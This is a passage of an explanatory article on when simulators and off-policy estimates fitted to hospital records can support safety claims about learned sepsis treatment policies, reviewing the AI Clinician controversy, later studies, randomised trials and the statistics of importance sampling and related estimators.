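# When can simulators built from logged data support safety claims about learned policies?

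## What is a simulator built from logged data, and what would a safety claim need from it?

A simulator built from logged data is a computer model of how part of the world responds to actions, with parameters estimated from records of past decisions and their outcomes. People use these data-fit simulators when a new decision rule is too costly or dangerous to try directly. Many of the worked examples come from medicine, but robotics, driving and automated dialogue have the same problem. The rule may be a table of drug doses, a neural network or, more recently, a language model. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses a language model to help choose treatments for sepsis, and estimates from past hospital records that the model's choices would score better than the doctors' did.

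### A dosing rule that nobody may simply try

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. Intensive care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and must repeatedly decide how much of each to give. Too little can leave the organs without enough blood, while too much fluid builds up and damages them. Experts disagree on the right doses, but hospitals have records of many thousands of these treatments, and a learning algorithm can search them for a dosing rule that looks better than what the doctors did.

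Suppose it finds one. Testing the rule directly would mean treating a large number of patients by it and counting the deaths. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that nobody wants to experiment with patients' lives without some evidence that the new strategy may beat current practice. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians would hesitate to use even a fully trained rule, and that using a half-trained one is out of the question. Researchers therefore need some evidence before the first patient is treated, and they have to look for it in the record of other people's decisions. That record contains the outcome of each treatment a patient received, but not what would have happened under a different treatment.

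### Policies, logs and values

Gottesman and colleagues set up the sepsis problem in the standard way. A *state*, $s$, is a summary of the patient at one moment, which they draw from 47 recorded features such as vital signs and laboratory results. An *action*, $a$, is a treatment choice, and they allow 25 in each four-hour interval by combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. A *reward*, $r$, is a number that scores what happened. Their reward is zero until the last interval, then positive if the patient survives and negative if not.

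A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Its *value* is the average total reward that would result if it were in charge:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T \,\right]$$

Many studies also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, so that early results count for more. If survival scores 1, death scores 0 and there is no discount, the policy value is the probability that a patient survives.

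The *behaviour policy*, $\pi_\beta$, is the policy that made the recorded decisions. In a hospital, those decisions come from hundreds of doctors with different habits, and $\pi_\beta$ summarises how often they chose each action in a given state. The *learned policy*, $\pi$, is the new rule whose safety is in doubt. The *log* is the record of states, actions and outcomes under $\pi_\beta$. Estimating $V(\pi)$ from this log is called *off-policy evaluation*. According to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), people need it whenever running the policy itself would be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal.

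It helps to write out the probability of one whole course of treatment, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, as Levine and colleagues do:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $d_0$ describes which patients arrive, and $T$ describes how a patient in state $s_t$ responds to action $a_t$. Replacing the doctors with the new rule changes only the factor $\pi$, which the developers know exactly because they made it. The whole difficulty is estimating $T$, because the log contains information about $T$ only for actions the doctors took in states their patients reached. The log's *coverage* of the learned policy is the extent to which those states and actions include the ones that would occur under the policy. A policy that copied the doctors would have excellent coverage but would not improve on their decisions. To improve on them, a policy must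 sometimes choose a different action, and the evaluator must then estimate what would have happened if the doctors had taken it.

### Three uses of a log

An evaluator can use the log without modelling $T$ by *reweighting* the recorded patients. Suppose doctors gave a drug to one in four patients in a certain state, and the learned policy would always give it. Each treated patient then counts four times, and the untreated ones drop out. Over a long treatment, the evaluator multiplies the weights from each decision into a single *importance weight* for each patient, which is how many times as likely that patient's sequence of actions is under the learned policy as under the behaviour policy.

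Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, evaluated a rule this way. The rule decides when to start vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure, in patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first one. They learned it from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on separate records, mostly from other hospitals. The rule's reweighted average was 31 points higher than the clinicians' on the study's reward scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. In the outside hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. The rule's score therefore relies on the smaller number of patients whose doctors happened to act as the rule would. No patient in the study was treated according to the rule, and the paper calls for randomised trials before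 any patient is. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses this study as its example, agree that off-policy evaluation cannot replace prospective testing for safety and efficacy.

Alternatively, the evaluator can estimate $T$ and *run the policy in the resulting simulator*. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) sorts the records of roughly 17,000 sepsis patients into 716 states and 25 actions, and estimates $T$ by simple counting. If doctors took an action 200 times in some state, and the patient next moved to a particular worse state 50 of those times, then a simulated patient who gets that action in that state moves to the worse state with probability 0.25. The policy can then treat any number of simulated patients. In this simulator, choosing actions at random gives a survival rate of 78%, and the best possible policy gives 88%.

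The simulator is attractive because it can join a step from one patient's record to a step from another's, and so follow a policy through a treatment that no real patient had from beginning to end. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of such simulators, states that they reduce the need for unsafe exploration but that a wrong one can amplify bias. Choudhary and colleagues offer their simulator as a test bed for algorithms and say explicitly that nobody should draw conclusions from it to guide medical practice.

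*Replay* needs less from the log. The evaluator shows the policy each recorded situation, notes what it would choose, and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, replayed 984,269 data points from intensive care to the AI Clinician, an earlier dosing policy for sepsis. They had defined four hazardous decisions beforehand, such as giving no fluids to a patient with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins. Clinicians had made a hazardous decision in 21,489 instances, and the AI Clinician recommended one in 20,079 instances. These results are solid evidence of what the policy would choose, but not of what would happen next, because the next entry in each record followed from the doctor's choice. Many of the patients would also never have been in the recorded situations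 if the policy had been treating them from the start.

### Three kinds of safety claim

"Safe" can mean several things here, and they put very different demands on a simulator.

Often the claim is that the learned policy does *better than current practice on average*, $V(\pi) > V(\pi_\beta)$. Some methods, which *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) groups under high-confidence policy improvement, aim to ensure this with a high stated probability. The behaviour policy produced the log, so the average of the recorded outcomes estimates its value without a simulator. The simulator only has to get the average under the learned policy right, and its errors may partly cancel if its predictions are too good for some patients and too bad for others.

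But the score has to measure what is being claimed. The vasopressin study's reward combines death with blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. Murray and colleagues observe that the small hourly rewards for lowering norepinephrine can add up to more than the penalty for a death. A higher average reward alone would therefore not have supported a claim about survival, but Kalimouttou and colleagues also scored each component separately, and the rule did better on mortality too.

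A stricter claim is that *harm stays below a stated limit*, such as fewer than one patient in a thousand suffering severe low blood sugar. Supporting this claim requires a definition of the harm and a simulator that outputs that event at the right frequency. How much error is tolerable depends on the limit. A simulator that is off by one percentage point can still help compare a death rate of 20% with one of 15%, but it can't show that a rate is below 0.1%.

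A good average result is also not enough to support a safety claim. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests policies in patient simulators built from clinical data, found that effectiveness and safety need not improve together. Festor and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for the four hazardous decisions. Its hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, but its estimated value also fell, from 99.5 to 90. Some drop was to be expected because the new reward subtracts points for those decisions.

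Another safety claim is that the policy *does nothing unacceptable in rare situations*. Average scores are almost useless for testing this. The combination of low blood pressure and low central venous pressure appeared in 661 of the 984,269 data points, so a policy could go wrong every time it occurred and the overall score would hardly change. The simulator must be able to generate such situations, including some that the log may lack, and respond correctly to the policy's actions in them.

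A simulator fitted by counting is weakest for actions that doctors rarely took. Where doctors took an action fewer than about 20 times in a state, Choudhary and colleagues had too few cases to estimate its effect, so they gave it the average effect of the more common actions in that state. They removed states where no action had enough cases. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but under them a policy that picks a highly unusual dose will get the results of ordinary care, and simulating more patients won't expose the danger. Replay is better for the narrower question of what the policy would choose, as long as the situation appears in the log.

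### Interventional correctness

What would a simulator have to be like for its answers to be right whichever policy one ran in it? Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, give a definition. (A digital twin is a simulator meant to predict how a particular real process will respond to interventions.) A twin is *interventionally correct* if, for every sequence of actions and practically every starting condition, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have if somebody took those actions. In symbols, with $x_0$ for the starting condition, $a_{1:T}$ for the actions, $X$ for the real process and $\hat{X}$ for the simulated one:

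$$\hat{X}_{1:T}(x_0, a_{1:T}) \;\overset{d}{=}\; X_{1:T}(a_{1:T}) \,\big|\, X_0 = x_0$$

The sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". The twin has to get the distribution of outcomes right over many patients, but it doesn't have to predict what will happen to any one patient. Cornish and colleagues note that the property carries over to policies, which choose each action based on what has happened so far.

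This is different from predicting well when everyone keeps acting as before. Their example is a fleet of cars in which hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers know how old their pads are, so those with old pads brake gently, but the log doesn't record pad age. In the log, hard braking therefore always works. A simulator that reproduces this pattern will match the data closely but will be wrong about a new policy that brakes hard in every car. This problem is called hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor, here pad age, influences both the action and its outcome.

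Simulators are usually checked on how well they predict. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, fitted a "patient model" to the records of 12,981 hospital patients with diabetes and trained an insulin-dosing policy by having it interact with the model. On patients held back for testing, predicted and measured blood glucose had a correlation of 0.70, and the typical error was 2.13 mmol/L, where the target range was 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. But doctors had also chosen the insulin doses for the test patients, so these figures measure how well the model forecasts glucose under doctors' dosing, not how accurate it would be for a dose that a doctor would have avoided.

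The team also evaluated the policy outside the simulator, first by having expert panels compare its doses with those of physicians, and then in a trial of 16 patients. Mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe hypoglycemia. However, the trial had no comparison group, and zero events in 16 patients is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with severe hypoglycemia in up to about 17% of patients.

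No single claim strictly requires full interventional correctness. A comparison of averages, for example, only requires the simulator to be correct for the courses of treatment that the learned policy would produce. Even full correctness covers only the quantities that the simulator represents and the kinds of patient who supplied the starting conditions, so a simulator that is correct for one hospital's patients may be wrong for another's. Cornish and colleagues also warn that their method for testing twins assumes that the real process stays the same between testing and use.

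## What did the sepsis studies claim, and what did their critics find?

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records is the AI Clinician, a system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reported that the value of its choices was on average reliably higher than that of human clinicians' choices. A few months later Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the clinicians in most runs of the same evaluation. The developers answered in detail and later planned studies at the bedside. Eight years after publication,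 there seem to be no published results on how patients fare when their doctors follow its advice.

### Why the right doses are uncertain

Sepsis lowers blood pressure by relaxing the blood vessels. Fluids raise it by filling the vessels, and vasopressors raise it by tightening them, so to some extent a doctor can reach the same pressure with more of either. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, which uses the AI Clinician as its example, describes the traditional sequence. Doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 mmHg. They first give fluid until the patient stops improving, usually at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, then start vasopressors if the shock persists.

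The evidence for this sequence is weak. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues note in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (2026) that guidelines only weakly recommend the 30 ml of fluid per kilogram and make no specific recommendation about when to start vasopressors. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, while vasopressors can reduce the blood supply to some tissues. The best balance probably also differs between patients and changes from hour to hour, which is hard to capture in a single guideline.

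Doctors therefore treat similar patients quite differently. This variation helps a learning algorithm because the log better covers policies that depart from usual practice.

### From hospital records to a policy

Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions that met the standard definition of sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital. For each admission they extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They divided this period into four-hour steps and averaged or summed the measurements within each step.

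A clustering algorithm then sorted these four-hour summaries into 750 groups of similar summaries. Each group became a state in the simulator, and two more states represented death and discharge. The team used the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor as actions and estimated the transition probabilities by counting, as in *ICU-Sepsis*. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They also let the policy choose only actions that clinicians had taken fairly often, reasoning that familiar options are safer.

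The reward was 100 if the patient was still alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step and no credit for short-term improvement. *Policy iteration* then found the best policy for this simulator. The algorithm starts with a random policy, calculates the expected reward from every state, switches each state to the action with the highest expected reward, and repeats until no switch raises the expected reward. The resulting policy is also the best one for patients only if the simulator is right.

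The team estimated the policy's value without the simulator, by reweighting what had happened to patients in the 20% of admissions they had held back. They ran the procedure 500 times, with a different random 80% of the data and a different clustering each time, producing 500 candidate policies. For each one they estimated the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means recalculating the score many times on random resamples of the patients. They then chose the candidate with the highest 95% lower bound, a value that the policy's true score should exceed with 95% confidence. This rule can select a policy with a lower average score over one with a higher average if the lower score is less uncertain.

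But the highest of 500 bounds is weaker evidence than a single bound, because it is probably high partly by luck. The AI policy's advantage also depended on how the team modelled the clinicians. When they kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' policy in 500 different ways, the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in only 66.4% of cases. The team still needed to test the result on other records.

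### The test on other hospitals

For that test, they used 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals in a database belonging to Philips, which supplies remote monitoring to intensive care units. The database did not record survival at 90 days, so they used survival to hospital discharge instead. On the scale from −100 to 100, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The team had chosen this policy from the candidates using the Boston data, so luck in that choice can't explain the gap.

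The values are easier to judge as death rates. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to the critics, gives the average length of a record in the study's data as 14.4 steps. Over that many steps, the discount shrinks the reward for a survivor from 100 to about 87. If the records from the other hospitals were similarly long, those patients' in-hospital death rate of 16.4% gives the clinicians a value of about 59, close to the reported 56.9. The AI policy's 84.5 would require fewer than two deaths per hundred patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that attempts to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed uniformly for 10 to 15 years, so an improvement this large would be astonishing and is a reason to examine the scoring method before believing in the policy.

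The AI Clinician study also presented evidence that didn't rely on reweighting. Mortality was lowest among patients whose average doses matched the AI Clinician's suggestions, and it rose as the gap widened, whether doctors gave more or less than suggested. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time on its advice. Doctors' doses were nevertheless close to its suggestions about 58% of the time for vasopressors and 36% for fluids.

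Good advice would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Jeter and colleagues observe that a patient who got 800 ml more fluid than the AI Clinician suggested may have been sicker from the start. The calculation also averaged the gap between the given and suggested doses over each patient's whole record. Komorowski and colleagues conceded in their reply that a patient who received a litre more than suggested and later a litre less would therefore count as a perfect match. They added that total absolute differences in dose gave different results.

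Publicity for the study went further than either result. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced that the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. Nobody could have observed this in the records, which covered only the doctors' own decisions. The journal article was more careful and said the work would clearly require prospective evaluation in clinical trials.

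### The no-drug policy

Jeter and colleagues began with a figure in the original article, where Komorowski and colleagues had also scored a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never gave fluid or vasopressors. In most of the 500 runs, the policy that gave neither scored higher than the clinicians. Withholding both from every patient with sepsis seems very unlikely to save lives, so Jeter and colleagues suspected a fault in the simulator or in the scoring.

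Komorowski and colleagues replied that a weighted score for the no-drug policy uses only patients who received no drugs. These were the healthiest patients, they said, so the score cannot be compared with the clinicians' score. They also denied that the AI policy had benefited from the same bias. If it had, they argued, it would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommends vasopressors more often than clinicians use them.

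Their explanation of the no-drug score is convincing, but it also means the method can give a high score to a dangerous policy. The defence of the AI policy is weaker. Its recommendations came from policy iteration in the simulator, and the weighted score was used only to choose among finished candidates. A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still score too high if the patients who count most in the weighting were likely to survive anyway.

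### A patient with low blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, because the original code was not yet available. They used 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the records into one-hour steps. These patients were much sicker than the original group, and 40% of them died. The best rebuilt policy had an estimated value of 40, which they translate into a death rate of about 30%.

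Jeter and colleagues then plotted the policy's advice for one patient. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, and the policy recommended no treatment. They blamed the reward, which was based only on survival at 90 days and so gave the algorithm no direct signal that low blood pressure calls for a vasopressor.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that this showed nothing about the AI Clinician. Jeter and colleagues had used a small part of the data and their own model, and had left out the patients for whom the question was whether to start a drug at all. Komorowski and colleagues called the patient "cherry-picked" and found the case strange, since the real doctors had also tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They suggested that something outside the data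 probably explained this.

They are right that one patient under a different model is poor evidence about the original. But the example shows that a policy can have a high estimated value and still give advice that looks dangerous, and neither the 84.5 nor the dose comparison could rule this out for the AI Clinician. Festor and colleagues later addressed the question more directly in a hazard study that replayed records to the real system.

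The developers had the stronger argument about the reward. They pointed out that earlier randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between different blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements sometimes worsen long-term survival. Rewarding blood pressure would teach the algorithm the connection that Jeter and colleagues wanted, but it could also teach the algorithm to improve blood pressure without improving survival.

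### Four-hour steps and unusual doses

Vasopressors act almost at once, but the data are averaged over four-hour steps. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure drops sharply and recovers after a vasopressor, all within one step. The record for that step may show normal average blood pressure alongside a vasopressor dose. An algorithm trained on such records could infer that patients with normal pressure benefit from vasopressors, and it could not learn how to respond to the drop.

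Komorowski and colleagues accepted that a four-hour time step is "quite coarse", calling it an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to follow rapid changes. They said later versions might use shorter steps. When challenged on the danger of giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, they replied that doctors disagree about when to start the drugs, but acknowledged that their first model could have learned some incorrect decisions. That admission is a serious concession for a safety claim. If the records blur the order of events within a step, adding more records of the same kind won't restore it.

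They were more confident that the AI Clinician would not recommend bizarre treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. The restriction guards against doses that nobody has tried. But in the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, the policy recommended an action that doctors had chosen at most 5% of the time.

The two sides also disagreed about the Philips data. The developers had excluded 331 of its 459 intensive care units for poor recording, and Jeter and colleagues doubted that the remainder was a fair test. They found that giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in the Boston data but no change in mortality in the Philips data. The developers attributed part of the difference to the smaller Boston test set, and said that the effects of restricting fluid were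 also uncertain in the medical literature. Jeter and colleagues also objected that, by their calculation, an implausible 83.5% of the Philips patients had sepsis. They had mistakenly left out more than 900,000 patients without signs of infection, and the developers' corrected figure was about 10%.

Though the exchange was sharp, the two groups did not disagree about whether the system was ready to use on patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly, and repeated that it needed prospective testing, on new patients as they arrive.

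### Plans for the bedside

Imperial planned those tests in stages. *AI Clinician XP1*, the British Health Research Authority's summary of the first study, describes running the software in "shadow mode" at two hospital groups. This means the software receives current patients' data and makes recommendations, but the doctors on duty don't see them. An ethics committee gave the study a favourable opinion in January 2022. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of 15. A study like this can show whether the software copes with live hospital data and how often it disagrees with doctors. Like replay, it can't show whether patients would do better if doctors followed its advice.

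The second study, XP2, was to put the recommendations on bedside computers in four intensive care units. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry, the researchers planned for 64 participants, counting doctors and patients. They wanted to test whether real-time use was feasible, in preparation for a large randomised trial. The entry also says that in XP1 the investigators had shown batches of patient data to off-duty doctors to check the algorithm's safety.

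XP2 was due to finish in June 2023. ClinicalTrials.Veeva still lists it as not yet enrolling, while AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* gives its status as unknown and its last update as February 2023. There appear to be no published results from XP1 or XP2, and no sign that the large trial has begun. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* studied how doctors responded to the system's dose suggestions in 24 patient scenarios, which can show whether advice changes a prescription but not whether the change helps patients.

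### Newer policies and the same kind of evidence

Other groups have continued to learn sepsis policies from hospital records. The vasopressin rule of Kalimouttou and colleagues addresses several complaints about the AI Clinician. It uses one-hour steps and a single yes-or-no decision, and its reward includes short-term measurements as well as death. Its developers also evaluated it with a regression that compared hours in which doctors acted as the rule would have with hours in which they didn't. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

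That result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. For the same patients, it was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose doctors started it, only 338 (14%) got it in the hour the rule suggested. The researchers also calculated that an unrecorded factor of moderate strength could account for the whole association.

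Murray and colleagues compare the finding with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. In those trials combined, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), so the benefit in the records is larger than one would expect. Better timing might explain some of this, and they cite other studies that suggest this, but they advise caution. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

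*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a policy for dosing steroids, learned from the records of 3,070 patients. Zhang and colleagues scored the policy with a model fitted to old records and reported a value of 1.94, against 1.84 for clinicians, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. These values are hard to reconcile with the reward, which is 1 for survival and −1 for death. Since 38.6% of the patients died, the clinicians' average should be about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding small bonuses for daily improvement, but even if every patient earned the maximum bonus on each of seven days, the average would be only about 1.3. Unless the published values are on some other scale, the model overestimated the value of the clinicians' policy, the only one whose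 results were already in the log, and a difference of 0.10 between two such estimates is weak evidence that the learned policy is better.

### What randomised trials have tested

As of December 2026, no randomised trial appears to have treated patients according to a sepsis dosing policy learned from logged data. The closest is a trial described by Clinical Trials Arena, in which 66 physicians treated 301 patients and some of the physicians received prompts from a language model made by the company Clariyon. The prompts were meant to help them follow an existing sepsis protocol, so the trial did not test a learned dosing policy.

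However, trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. Peake and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 patients with septic shock, at 51 sites in three countries, to restricted fluid with early vasopressors or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Treatment differed substantially between the groups. Over the first 24 hours, the vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid, and 86.5% of its patients got a vasopressor, compared with 67.6% in the fluids group.

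The outcomes were almost the same. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. By day 90, 16.4% of the vasopressor group and 14.4% of the fluids group had died (relative risk 1.14, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54). Fluid in the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%). Peake and colleagues warn that reporting bias may have contributed to this difference, because staff knew which treatment each patient was getting.

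This trial did not test the AI Clinician. Peake and colleagues gave each group one broad strategy in the emergency department, whereas the AI Clinician is meant to identify which intensive care patients need more of which treatment. A policy could in principle do well by choosing the right patients, even if making the same shift for everyone achieves nothing. But the results make it hard to believe that the average shift towards vasopressors would bring anything like the benefit implied by the 2018 estimate. The interval allows for a relative reduction in deaths of at most about 15%, while the AI Clinician's score would require preventing the large majority of deaths. The effect also did not differ meaningfully by age, sex, severity or source of infection, but these groups are much coarser than the AI Clinician's 750 patient states, so finer tailoring might still help.

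A similar test of earlier vasopressin is under way. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial in which hospitals alternate between two recommended thresholds for adding vasopressin, which are doses of other vasopressors equivalent to 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Kalimouttou and colleagues' rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, while clinicians started it at 0.37. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 2026, but there seems to be no published result yet. The result will show whether starting earlier helps on average, though it will be weaker evidence about the learned rule, which also uses lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began.

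## How is a policy scored from decisions it did not make, and why does the score fail?

Komorowski and colleagues scored both the AI Clinician and the no-drug policy by *weighted importance sampling*, one of several methods for estimating a policy's value from decisions it did not make. The methods differ in how they handle courses of treatment that no patient received in full. In long treatments such as sepsis care, the methods' errors can be so large that a random policy, or one that never treats anybody, scores higher than the doctors.

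### Importance sampling

A policy's value is the average reward over every possible course of treatment $\tau$, each counted as often as it would occur under the policy. Multiplying and dividing by the probability of the same course under the doctors changes nothing:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{\tau} p_{\pi}(\tau)\,R(\tau)=\sum_{\tau} p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)\,\frac{p_{\pi}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)$$

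The right-hand side is an average over treatments as the doctors gave them, with each total reward $R(\tau)$ multiplied by a ratio. The probabilities of which patients arrive ($d_0$) and how they respond ($T$) appear on both the top and the bottom of that ratio, so they cancel, which is why reweighting needs no model of $T$. What remains is the importance weight:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i$$

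If the behaviour policy is known and the recorded states include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it would be right on average over many logs.

It also requires that doctors sometimes took every action the new policy might take. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) derives the error when they did not. For a single decision, if $U(s)$ is the set of actions missing from the log in state $s$ and $\bar R(s,a)$ is the average reward an action would really earn, then

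$$\text{Bias}=-\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{a\in U(s)}\pi(a\mid s)\,\bar R(s,a)\Big]$$

The calculation assigns zero reward to actions missing from the log. An untried treatment therefore looks fatal if survival scores 1 and death 0, but harmless if survival scores 0 and death −1.

### How quickly the patients run out

Most learned treatment policies are *deterministic*, which means they always choose the same action in a given state. A patient's weight therefore falls to zero the first time the doctor chooses a different action from the policy's. If doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time at each of 13 steps, the chance that a patient's whole treatment matches is $0.7^{13}$, or about 1%. Only about 37 of 3,855 patients would then count toward the score. With 20 steps, only about three would.

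Each matching patient has a weight of $1/0.7^{13}$, or about 103. If 50 patients happened to match instead of 37, and 40 of them survived, the estimated survival rate would be 107%. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the variance of importance sampling can easily grow exponentially with the number of steps. It also gives a standard formula for a confidence interval that holds for any distribution of outcomes. In this example, the formula gives a margin of more than 200 percentage points either way. Guaranteed intervals like this are usually too wide to use, so researchers tend to rely on approximate ones.

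### Weighted and per-decision versions

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the example, this gives 40 survivors out of 50, or 80%. The result is now an average of real outcomes, so it can't exceed the best of them. But even if the true survival rate were 80%, an estimate from 37 patients would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

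This stability comes with bias. With only one patient in the log, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome under the doctors. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes the same pattern for its own weighted estimator, whose expected value starts at the behaviour policy's value and moves towards the new policy's as records accumulate. This bias is a problem for safety claims because a dangerous policy with little data may look about as safe as current practice.

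*Per-decision importance sampling* uses the fact that a later action can't change an earlier reward. It multiplies the reward at step $t$ only by the ratios up to that step:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_t w_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}, \qquad w_{i,t}=\prod_{k\le t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{\pi_\beta(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}$$

This adds no bias and usually reduces the variance. It helps most when rewards arrive throughout treatment, as they might in diabetes care, where each hour with normal blood glucose could earn a reward. When the only reward is survival at the end, every ratio still enters the product, so the method does not reduce the variance. An evaluator can combine the two ideas by dividing by the sum of the weights at each step.

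### Fitted Q evaluation

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids weights altogether. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect if a patient in state $s$ gets action $a$ now and the new policy makes every later decision. The evaluator starts with $Q_0=0$ and repeatedly fits a regression to the logged steps, with this target for each step:

$$y = r+\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state in the record. The first regression predicts the immediate reward, the second predicts the reward over two steps, and so on. The policy's estimated value is the average of the last regression's predictions for the patients' starting states, using the actions the policy would choose there.

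A regression estimate uses every recorded step, even if the doctor departed from the policy a few hours later, so it varies much less from sample to sample. But where doctors never took the policy's preferred action, the regression has to extrapolate from other patients and doses. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* warns that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data, which makes regression estimates less credible.

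In sepsis, the regression may also have little to learn. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on the records of 33,779 patients to predict changes in illness severity over the next 6 to 18 hours. The models did about as well without the fluid and vasopressor doses as with them, and shuffling the doses at test time made little difference. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have failed to use the doses well. But a Q regression with the same weakness would assign similar values to very different policies, including dangerous ones.

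### Doubly robust estimation

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from a regression's prediction and uses weighted outcomes to correct it. For one decision, with $\hat R(s,a)$ the predicted reward and $\hat V(s)$ the average prediction under the new policy, each patient contributes

$$\hat V(s)+\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}\big(r-\hat R(s,a)\big)$$

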